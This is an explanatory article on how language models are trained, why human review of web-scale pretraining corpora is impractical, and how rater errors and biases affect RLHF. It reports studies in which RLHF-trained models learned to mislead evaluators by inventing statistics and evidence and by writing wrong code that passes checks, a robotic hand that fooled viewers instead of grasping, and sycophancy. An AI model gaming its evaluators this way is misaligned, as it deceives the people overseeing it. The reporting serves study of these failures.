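# Human feedback and the limits of human supervision over web-scale training data

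## How a language model is trained and where people judge it

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numerical parameters in stages. They first use an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, then a much smaller set of examples, judgements and automatic checks that turn the model into an assistant. People look at some of the material used in the later stages but almost none of the text used in the first.

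### From text to assistant

Models read text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in the corpus, the whole body of pretraining text. Suppose a passage begins "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.6, its loss on that token is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. At a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.11. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make "Paris" more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and styles of argument, because all of these help with prediction.

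Pretraining can grow so large because nobody has to mark the answers. The right answer is whatever token came next on the page, so a page with a false claim supplies targets in the same way as a page with a true one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called this objective misaligned because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

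The next stage, midtraining, is shorter and uses selected or synthetic (model-written) documents, often mathematics, code and worked questions. The term is recent and loosely defined; *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. Everything after midtraining is post-training. It usually starts with fine-tuning, which applies the same next-token loss to example conversations in which an assistant answers well. Training on preferences follows, and then reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own answers and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

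### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the classic way to bring human judgement into post-training. Developers give a fine-tuned model a prompt and sample several outputs. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt yields different answers. A person reads the outputs and says which is better. A judgement that one output beats another for a given prompt is called a comparison. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to rank between four and nine outputs at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt.

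Training will generate far more outputs than people can compare, so the developers fit a reward model: a second model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score r. It is typically a language model with its last layer swapped for one that gives a score, so it too has been through pretraining on text that nobody checked. To connect scores with comparisons, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every output has a hidden strength p greater than zero and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score r turns this into

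P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5.

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.3. The difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that a person will choose A 77% of the time. If the person does choose A, the loss is −ln 0.77, about 0.26, and training pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If the person chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.23, about 1.46, and training pushes the scores closer together, more than three times as strongly. After many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where they best predict the choices as a whole.

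The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, so no particular score means "good" or "true". The judgements behind the scores are also relative. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often just the better of those shown, and that sometimes every answer shown is wrong.

The last step trains the language model itself against the reward model. The algorithm looks for the model π that maximises

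E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is a prompt, y is an output that π generates for it, and E is the average over many prompts and outputs. π₀ is the starting model, normally the fine-tuned one. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the outputs of π. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as π favours outputs that are improbable under π₀. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence from π₀. Without that penalty, the model may drift towards outputs that the reward model scores highly but people do not like.

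The trade-off shows in a case where A and B are the only possible outputs, the starting model picks each half the time, and β is 1. Leaving the model unchanged gives an average reward of 0.9 and no penalty. Always answering A gives a reward of 1.5 and a penalty of ln 2, about 0.69, for a lower total of 0.81. The optimum is to answer A about 77% of the time, which gives an average reward of 1.22, a penalty of 0.15 and a total of 1.07. With β at 0.1, the optimum is to answer A more than 99.99% of the time.

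In the textbook case, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors write demonstrations and rank model outputs. The fine-tuning set had 12,725 training prompts with answers written by labellers. The reward model learned from rankings on 33,207 prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,144 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the outputs.

### The stages of one open model

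InstructGPT is now out of date, and the leading companies publish little about what replaced it. The best-documented recent example is OLMo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) along with the final models. Researchers still rely on these releases. For example, *Represented but misread* (2026) used OLMo 3 to follow changes from one post-training stage to the next. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the same sequence of stages for another fully open model, so the order is not unique to OLMo 3.

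The table covers the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, the version for ordinary chat. Its developers fine-tuned it from a checkpoint of Think, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Instruct's training also includes the Think examples.

| Stage | Amount | Where the text or the score came from |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents | Web pages (76% of tokens), academic PDFs, code and other sources; rules and classifiers made the selection |
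| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens in 236 million documents | More than half synthetic; the rest web pages, PDFs and code |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | Long documents, mixed with midtraining data |
| Fine-tuning (Think) | 2,268,468 examples | Prompts from existing collections; other models wrote the reasoning and answers |
| Fine-tuning (Instruct) | 2,152,112 examples | Mostly existing collections; GPT-4.1 replaced answers from older models |
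| Preference training | 259,922 pairs | Model-written answers; a fixed rule or a GPT judge chose between them |
| Reinforcement learning | 171,950 prompts | Programs and an AI judge scored the answers |

This corpus is small by the standards of the field. Ettinger and colleagues put it at about a sixth of the data used to train Qwen 3 32B, a comparable model from Alibaba. It still contains well over four trillion words, far more than any group of people could read.

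The preference row includes no human judges, though a reader who knows RLHF from InstructGPT will expect them there. For many of the pairs, neither a person nor a model judged the answers. The developers gave each prompt to a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and a tiny one from the same family, Qwen 3 0.6B, and labelled the large model's answer as better. For other pairs, a GPT model scored answers from a pool of models, and the developers kept the worst as the rejected answer. Their first attempt at these judged pairs had brought no improvement, and they suspect that every candidate answer was too good for the model to learn from the contrast.

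The rule is crude, but it works because the useful information is in the difference between the two answers. Ettinger and colleagues started with a development version of the Think model that averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks. When they trained it to imitate the large model's answers, the average fell to 64.5. When they trained it to prefer those same answers over the tiny model's, the average rose to 72.9.

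OLMo 3 also departs from the two formulas. For preference training, its developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model. DPO increases the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. In the reinforcement learning stage, programs compare mathematical answers with a reference, run code against tests and check whether a response meets the constraints in its prompt. Another language model scores open-ended chat between 0 and 1. The developers also dropped the KL penalty and report that training stayed stable without it.

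People do turn up elsewhere:

- Annotators helped to work out which types of PDF should count as private (a bank statement, say, as against a conference paper). Two Gemma models then applied the scheme to about 156 million PDFs, one looking at the first page of each and the other at the first 5,000 characters.
- Members of the team inspected text that the training data shared with benchmark questions, to decide which overlaps mattered, and removed some unsuitable chat prompts by hand.
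- They designed candidate mixtures of preference prompts partly by intuition. A footnote explains why they capped the share from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations: "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too."
- At the end of each post-training stage they tried out candidate checkpoints with a series of questions, which they call a "vibe test", and let the impressions influence which one to keep. This had real consequences. They chose a model with shorter answers over one with higher benchmark scores, largely because the testers liked it better.

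Users and annotators also wrote many of the prompts. But the recipe has no step where a person reads two answers and picks one for the model to learn from.

How far this holds for the leading commercial models is hard to know. Lambert, who also worked on OLMo 3, writes that professional workforces produce datasets for the most popular models, and he describes a contract of about $500,000 for six weeks of preference data as small. He also says that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. Some companies probably buy far more human judgement than OLMo 3 used. OLMo 3 has one preference pair for roughly every 14,900 pretraining documents. Even a company that collected a hundred times as many pairs, all judged by people, would have only one for every 149 documents, and those people would still be judging the model's answers rather than the documents.

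### Feedback and supervision

Two words that people often use interchangeably need separating here. Feedback is a judgement on an output: this answer is better than that one, this answer is wrong. Supervision is control over what the model learns. A person supervises the training of a model, in this sense, to the extent that they can tell what a piece of training will teach and keep it out if it is bad. (The standard term "supervised fine-tuning" is no guide. "Supervised" there means only that each example comes with a target answer, and in OLMo 3 other models wrote most of those targets.)

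Feedback can help people supervise a model, but only indirectly. Suppose someone asks whether two common painkillers are safe to take together, the model gives two answers, and a labeller with medical training prefers the accurate one. The algorithm then changes the parameters to make similar answers more probable. The labeller has no say in which parameters change, and many different changes would have had the same effect on this prompt. The labeller's choice also doesn't show whether the model got its answer from a pharmacology textbook or a forum post that happened to be right, or what the model would say about a third drug. And if some document in the corpus had taught the model to answer differently whenever an unusual phrase appears in the question, a labeller who never saw the phrase would have no reason to suspect it.

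Human feedback can still have a strong effect. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. More than 96% of their data was in English, yet the trained models sometimes followed instructions in other languages, and they could answer questions about code, which was also rare in the data. A few tens of thousands of prompts had changed behaviour well beyond the cases that anyone judged. That is encouraging, since no developer could collect a judgement for every situation, but it also means that nobody checked most of the change. It is therefore unclear what judgements on a small sample of outputs can establish about a model when nobody has read the text that formed it.

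## Complete review: what reading a whole corpus would take

The most direct way to supervise pretraining would be to read the whole corpus first and remove whatever the model should not learn from. In a complete review, every item is checked by someone who can recognise a bad one and has the power to reject it. For example, a newspaper editor who reads every letter before printing any of them is doing a complete review.

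Developers do several things that resemble complete review. They sample a corpus by reading some of the documents and inferring what the rest are like. They document it by recording where the text came from and what they did to it. People can write a record such as "four million pages from a crawl of Portuguese news sites, duplicates removed" without reading the text. Developers also disclose some of that record by publishing it. These practices are all worth having, but a corpus can go through all of them and still contain a harmful page that no person has seen.

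### The cost of one reading

A corpus of 15 trillion tokens holds about 11 trillion words, at three quarters of a word per token. An adult silently reads English at roughly 240 words a minute, or 14,400 an hour, so reading the corpus once would take about 780 million hours. That is a year's work for 390,000 people, each working 2,000 hours. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $16 billion.

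The cost is proportional to the number of tokens. The table also includes OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, whose corpus is one of the largest of publicly known size.

| Corpus | Tokens | Hours to read once | Working years | Wages at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 5.93 trillion | 309 million | 154,000 | $6.2 billion |
| Worked example | 15 trillion | 781 million | 391,000 | $15.6 billion |
| Qwen 3 | about 36 trillion | 1.9 billion | 940,000 | $37.5 billion |

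These sums are large, but cost alone does not rule out one reading, because AI companies already spend more. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) put planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The four plans total about $740 billion, much of it for data centres. One reading of the 15-trillion-token corpus would cost about 2% of that total, and one reading of a corpus the size of Qwen 3's would cost about 5%.

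That estimate, though, assumes a reader who never stops to look anything up. If the work needed people who earn $100 an hour and read at half the speed because they check what they read, the cost for 15 trillion tokens would rise tenfold to $156 billion, more than Meta's capital budget.

### What people have found by reading samples

No developer is known to have attempted a complete review of a corpus this size, but people have read samples of web-scale data. In the best-known case, *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) audited five public datasets that other researchers had built automatically, mostly from web pages, to train translation and language models. Each dataset is divided into corpora by language, and the audit covered 205 of these, such as the Shona part of the mC4 dataset. The team drew about 100 random lines from each corpus, and 51 volunteers, who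 between them knew about 70 languages, marked each line as usable, in the wrong language, or not language at all. In the three datasets that pair sentences with their translations, the volunteers could also mark a translation as wrong.

In 87 of the 205 corpora, fewer than half of the sampled lines were usable, and in 15, none were. The raters were told to be forgiving, so the true quality was probably even lower.

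| Dataset | Corpora audited | Usable lines, every language counted equally | Usable lines, languages weighted by size | Corpora less than half usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |

The gap between the two percentage columns helps explain why nobody had reported most of these faults. English makes up 43% of the sentences in OSCAR. A line drawn at random from the whole of mC4 has a more than 63% chance of being in one of its eight largest languages, where the text is nearly perfect. The datasets' creators had also tuned and tested them mainly on large languages.

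Many of the faults were obvious once someone looked. Much of the "Hawaiian" in mC4 was Twi, a language of Ghana. WikiMatrix paired an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK with a Dutch one naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands, as if they were translations. A translation model trained on enough such pairs could learn to swap facts.

The volunteers found all this by reading about 21,000 sentences out of roughly 18 billion. The team favoured the smallest languages rather than choosing at random, so the averages are rough. A sample of 100 lines can also reveal only gross faults, and will nearly always miss a problem that affects one line in ten thousand. The question was also easy. A native speaker needed less than two minutes to confirm that 100 well-formed English sentences were English, which is much faster than reading them for sense. The same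 job could take two hours in an unfamiliar language. Judging whether a page of medical advice is sound would be slower in any language.

### The argument against complete review

Set out in full, the argument that complete review is out of reach has five premises:

1. There is too much text for people to read.
2. Readers make mistakes, and even a low error rate lets many bad documents through.
3. Readers can reject only what they know to look for.
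4. Some harm is not visible in any single document.
5. Every new model has a new corpus, so the work never ends.

The arithmetic above weakens the premise about volume, which people usually raise first. The remaining problem is more about people than money. A company would have to recruit hundreds of thousands of readers with the right languages and expertise, and some of them would spend their days reading the worst material on the web. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that safety and moderation workers already face sustained exposure to disturbing content, which raises serious questions about their mental health. They also point out that many people whose writing is in these corpora do not know it is there. A complete review would require strangers to read all of that writing.

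Even careful readers would miss many bad documents. Suppose that one in 10,000 of OLMo 3's 3.87 billion pretraining documents is bad, or 387,000 in total, and that a reader catches 95% of them. The reader would miss about 19,000. A second reader who made independent mistakes would cut that to about 970 but double the reading. Mistakes are rarely independent, though, because careful readers often misjudge the same documents. Error rates also depend heavily on the reader and the text. In their audit, Kreutzer and colleagues compared volunteers who did not know a language with people who did. For CCAligned, the two groups agreed 79% of the time on whether a line was usable. When the volunteers had to choose among all six detailed codes, agreement was 66% for CCAligned and 98% for OSCAR. Removing 95% of the bad documents would still be a considerable achievement, and whether the rest matter depends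 on how many bad documents it takes to change a model.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) observes that anyone who audits a model for bias needs to know beforehand which social groups might be affected, and will miss those they did not think of. The same holds for someone auditing a corpus. Standards also shift over time. The paper gives the example of the #MeToo movement, which changed what many people regard as sexually inappropriate behaviour, so a reader who approved a page before the movement might reject it afterwards.

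Reading teaches people what to look for, up to a point. The volunteers in the language audit discovered that none of their codes fit a sentence that was correct but unnatural, but they would have had to reread the earlier lines to apply that lesson. Rereading a full corpus after each such discovery could cost another $16 billion.

Some harms don't show in any single document, and this is the one obstacle to complete review that better readers and bigger budgets would not reduce. Bender and colleagues cite research that found gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction are overrepresented in texts about mental illness. Each of those texts could be accurate and humane, giving a reader no reason to reject it. Someone could find the pattern by counting how often these topics appear across the corpus, but that is a different task from reviewing documents.

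A new model does not always need an entirely fresh review. Developers who kept a record of an earlier review do not need to reread web pages that have not changed, so later models should require less reading. Synthetic text, which OLMo 3's developers used heavily in midtraining, is an exception because a developer can generate a new batch for every release.

A complete human review of a corpus is therefore not possible, though volume is a smaller part of the reason than people tend to assume. A rich company could have people read every page, and this would probably catch a great deal. The review would still be incomplete, because some of the harm doesn't come from any single page that a reader, however able, should reject.

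### Documentation debt

A developer that cannot review everything could still decline to collect more than it can account for. Bender and colleagues recommend including documentation in the planned cost of a dataset and collecting only as much text as that budget can cover. This is their remedy for what they call documentation debt, which means holding datasets that are both undocumented and too large to document afterwards.

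The best argument for documenting a corpus as it is collected is that the people collecting the text know which sites it came from, on what dates and under what rules. Much of that knowledge is lost once they merge the text with other sources and remove duplicates, and recovering it takes far more work than recording it would have. Without it, someone the model later harms cannot show where the fault came from, and the developers cannot find the fault to repair it.

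Outside researchers found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned in the training data for GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. Bender and colleagues also dispute that size alone makes a dataset broad. OpenAI collected GPT-2's text by following links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29.

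Documenting sources demands less than complete review, since a developer can describe a source properly without reading every page of it. But it would still limit the size of a corpus. The obvious objection is that these models are good because their corpora are so large, so a developer that used only what it could document would fall behind one that didn't.

In their language audit, Kreutzer and colleagues compared a translation model's performance in 21 languages with the data available for each, using datasets of the kind the model had trained on. Performance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the amount of data and 0.44 with the share of usable lines, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. The best predictor, at 0.73, was the amount of data multiplied by the usable share, which is roughly the number of good sentences. Size was a better predictor than cleanliness,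 as the reply from scale would suggest, but some of the data counted in that size was junk. With only 21 languages, the difference between 0.66 and 0.73 is too small to rely on.

The open release of OLMo 3 also partly answers the reply from scale, since it shows that a corpus of trillions of tokens can still leave a usable record. It is less clear whether a company could do the same for six times as much text, some of it licensed or taken from its own users. In any case, the reply from scale is a reason for a company to refuse the limit, and it does not help a person who has been harmed and cannot find out why.

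### What developers disclose and what the law requires

In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked what developers had published about pretraining for 41 releases from 17 model families. They applied 24 yes-or-no criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard run from Stanford. The average release met 8.9 criteria. Releases that came with substantial training code and data averaged 16.1, while those that offered little beyond the model's parameters averaged 5.2. The sample did not include models that companies offer only as a service, without the parameters.

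Of the details about the data itself, developers most often disclosed its size. Documentation for 37 of the 41 releases gave the size of the corpus, but only two releases met the criterion for a breakdown by language and three for a breakdown by domain. OLMo 3 met 17 criteria but not the one on languages. Outsiders can therefore work out how much reading most of these corpora would take, but not the mix of languages and domains they would be reading.

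Newer releases generally scored no better than older ones. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's first three entries each scored 6, and its latest scored 3. Meta named the data sources for the first Llama model and gave each one's share, but it has not published an equivalent since. A low score shows only that the published documents did not satisfy some criteria, and the developer may well keep a fuller record in private. If it doesn't, it could not carry the results of a review from one corpus to the next, which was the best hope of making repeated reviews practical.

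The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models on the EU market to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires them to list the large public datasets they used and name the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken, with a lighter rule for small companies. They must also describe their use of user data and synthetic data. They report the amount of text in one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The 15-trillion-token corpus and Qwen 3's fall in the same range, though reading the second would cost about $22 billion more. Providers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources, and the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rule, will not check individual works.

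The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, while providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

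Before enforcement, compliance was poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 and found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and graded all five against 242 criteria. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss model, earned an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, so it is possible to fill in the form well. Microsoft's document got a D and an F. Microsoft answered a question about whether public data had gone into the model with the statement "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

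California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has sued to block the law, arguing that it forces the company to speak and to give up trade secrets (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). A federal judge refused in March to suspend the law for xAI, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November.

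OpenAI's disclosure under the California law sorts its data into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. It does not show whether a particular drawing was in the corpus or whether anyone had looked at a particular page. Neither the California law nor the EU's requires developers to have people read the text. The EU form has a section on how the provider kept illegal content out of the training data, but its examples of suitable measures are blacklists, keywords and classifiers.

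## What a single human judgement can and cannot show

Since nobody reads the whole corpus, people who take part in training mostly judge the model's outputs. Each comparison of two outputs is a kind of measurement, and the person making it can make errors. Having more people judge the same pair reduces some of these errors but not others, and training can make the others much more common.

### What the rater sees

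Nieman Lab described the work of Partika, a rater on the platform Outlier. She mostly works in 30-minute blocks, reading real, anonymised chats from products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT and rating the responses against a rubric. Most projects pay about $17 to $20 an hour. If a user has asked for a cover letter based on a job description, she checks that the letter includes the experience the job calls for, is grammatical and has the right tone. Many of the chats are about factual subjects, including literature, mathematics and health.

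She can see everything on that checklist for the cover letter. Like the labeller in the painkiller example, she can't see what the model learned from, how it would treat a different applicant, or why it put one part of this applicant's career first. If the letter praises an award the employer recently won, she has to look it up or take it on trust. More time would help her check the award, but it wouldn't let her see those other things.

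Training also discards part of what raters notice. Lambert describes five-point scales, from "A much better" to "B much better", and eight-point scales with no option for a tie. Developers commonly reduce these answers to a win for A or B before they train the reward model. A rater who found A slightly clearer and a rater who caught B recommending a dangerous dose would then both be recorded as choosing A.

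### Errors that average out and errors that do not

A rater who judges the same pair twice will sometimes change their answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had participants compare two chatbot answers to questions from their own chat histories, one written with access to facts about their lives and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, though with so few pairs that gap could be chance.

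Suppose a rater has a settled preference and reports it correctly with probability q each time. Two reports then match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.68 when q is 0.8. Ignoring ties, a rater whose reports match 68% of the time would therefore misreport their own preference one time in five.

This is random error, and it averages out. Suppose that eleven raters judge a pair, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that at least six are right is

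Σ (from k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) · 0.7^k · 0.3^(11 − k) ≈ 0.92,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of eleven. Three such raters would give a correct majority 78% of the time, and a hundred or so would almost never get it wrong.

The result depends on raters making their errors independently. Suppose instead that all the raters know the answer to 70% of the questions and share the same misconception about the other 30%. Each rater is as accurate as before, but a majority of eleven, or even eleven thousand, is now right only 70% of the time. Adding raters can even reduce accuracy. If a common belief leaves each rater only a 30% chance of being right on some question, a majority of eleven will be right 8% of the time, so the developer would do better to ask one person.

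A shared bias is an error that raters have in common. According to Lambert, raters give too much weight to the opening of an answer and tend to favour flattery, length and certain kinds of formatting. Developers can detect and correct for the biases towards length and formatting fairly easily. The bias towards flattery is harder to deal with because it is a human weakness and the instructions to raters often don't cover it.

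The choice of raters matters too. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that roughly half of OpenAI's InstructGPT raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. OpenAI also selected raters for agreement with its own researchers. Selecting raters this way raises measured agreement, but may do so by leaving out people who would have disagreed for good reasons.

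Training can exploit a bias that raters share if the model can produce outputs that trigger it. Under the RLHF objective with a KL penalty, the optimal model multiplies the starting model's odds of one output over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in their scores. Suppose that 2% of the starting model's answers contain an invented statistic, which impresses raters, and that the reward model therefore scores those answers two points higher. With β at 0.5, their odds rise by a factor of e^4, about 55, and their share rises from 2% to 53%. Someone who checked the raters' work before training would have seen them fooled by at most one answer in fifty, and might reasonably have accepted that error rate.

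The same thing can happen without any words. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that learned from people who judged it from flat images. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move into the viewers' line of sight, because they could not tell this apart from grasping.

### What agreement between raters measures

Developers often have no answer key for the outputs that raters compare, so they measure how often the raters agree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts with at least a master's degree compared long research reports, and three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so researchers often convert agreement into a kappa score, where 0 means chance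 and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa here is (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.43. It was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts. The researchers had already removed the weaker reports, so the remaining choices were difficult. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 pairs of answers from two models.

Agreement of 71.4% could arise in two very different ways:

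- Every pair has a better report, and each expert independently picks it about 83% of the time.
- The experts all agree on 43% of the pairs, and on the other 57% they have no common view and might as well toss coins.

Whether the experts are making slips or have no common view, we would expect all three to agree on about 57% of pairs. That is close to the real figure, so the agreement data cannot show which explanation is right. Adding more experts per pair would settle nearly every case if they are making slips, but it would not help if they have no common view.

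The study calls 71.4% a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels. That holds in the coin-tossing case, but in the other case a model that always picked the better report would match the majority of three experts about 92% of the time.

High agreement does not mean raters are right. In *TaP*, AI judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. This may be because they were more accurate than the human raters, or only because they had more habits in common.

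### An experiment on persuasion

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

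The team trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model built for the task and one with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. The team noticed that their evaluators mostly ran two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

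People then judged the outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 evaluators who judged the answers to the questions were recruited on Upwork, and many were teachers, writers or editors. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run the code.

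| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted as correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models barely got more answers right. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up judging less accurately than chance. They did not put in less effort after the models were trained. They still used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote some programs that were wrong but still passed every test an evaluator thought to write.

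The programming task also provides rare evidence that evaluators make the same mistakes. Their verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another and at 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If two evaluators' mistakes had been unrelated, their verdicts would have correlated at about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24, so most of their agreement came from something other than the program's correctness.

Later work weakened the main result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the code that the question-answering model had trained on passages cut to 482 tokens. They estimated that 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models had not seen the passage, so they couldn't recognise a right answer either, and the model had little to learn except how to sound convincing.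 When they re-ran the training, the model settled on one letter, either A or B, for about 98% of its answers.

They repaired the setting that used the general reward model. They switched to a newer language model that could take in the whole story, let it reason before answering, and also showed the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information, although their paper had not mentioned this.

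Chandna and colleagues tested one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They found truncation in the programming task too, affecting about a third of the problems, but did not retrain that model. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The evaluators' errors were real, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary RLHF produces them. It is better evidence about the narrower case in which a model is rewarded for answers that the judge cannot check.

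### Label errors in HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, has 160,800 training pairs of responses that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. Song, Watson and colleagues audited it in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, published in July 2026. For each pair, they found the 15 other pairs with the most similar prompts. They had a language model estimate how likely the recorded choice was, first alone and then with one of those neighbours as a worked example. They considered a label suspicious if the neighbours moved the estimate unusually far in either direction.

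The team took the 8,500 most suspicious pairs, about 5% of the total, and set each beside the neighbour that contradicted it most. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to check whether either label was wrong. The check confirmed a problem in 41% of cases and identified 3,873 flawed records, or 2.4% of the training set. In some of them, the rater had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal.

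The real number could be much higher. Gemini also flagged 14.9% of a random sample, a rate that would mean about 24,000 bad labels across the dataset. Gemini may instead be flagging too many labels, and no people re-judged them. In the dataset's separate test set, the team had two more models check the suspicious pairs, and each pair of models agreed on only 60–68% of them. Gemini by itself found 191 errors there, while at least two models agreed on 118 and all three agreed on 38.

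Repairing the training labels helped a little. Song and colleagues trained one copy of a model on the original data and another on a version with 2,890 labels reversed and 974 pairs removed. Accuracy rose from 68.5% to 69.0% on the original test set and from 69.2% to 69.8% on a corrected one. They did only one full training run for each version, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

The gain was small partly because the good labels had largely outweighed the bad ones. After training on the unrepaired data, the model matched the recorded label on 71% of clean records but only 41% of flawed ones, so it had mostly learned the opposite of the flawed labels despite training on them.

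This is what the majority-vote arithmetic predicts for scattered mistakes, and it is good news for anyone collecting human judgements. But the audit looks for labels that clash with their neighbours. If raters throughout the dataset had preferred longer answers regardless of quality, the audit would have found little, because their labels would have agreed with one another.

### The people who do the rating

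Mistakes also depend on how rating work is organised. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported on leaked documents about hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. The contractors rate and critique the replies, partly to reduce sycophancy, a fault associated with ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. Anthropic told the site that it also uses human review.

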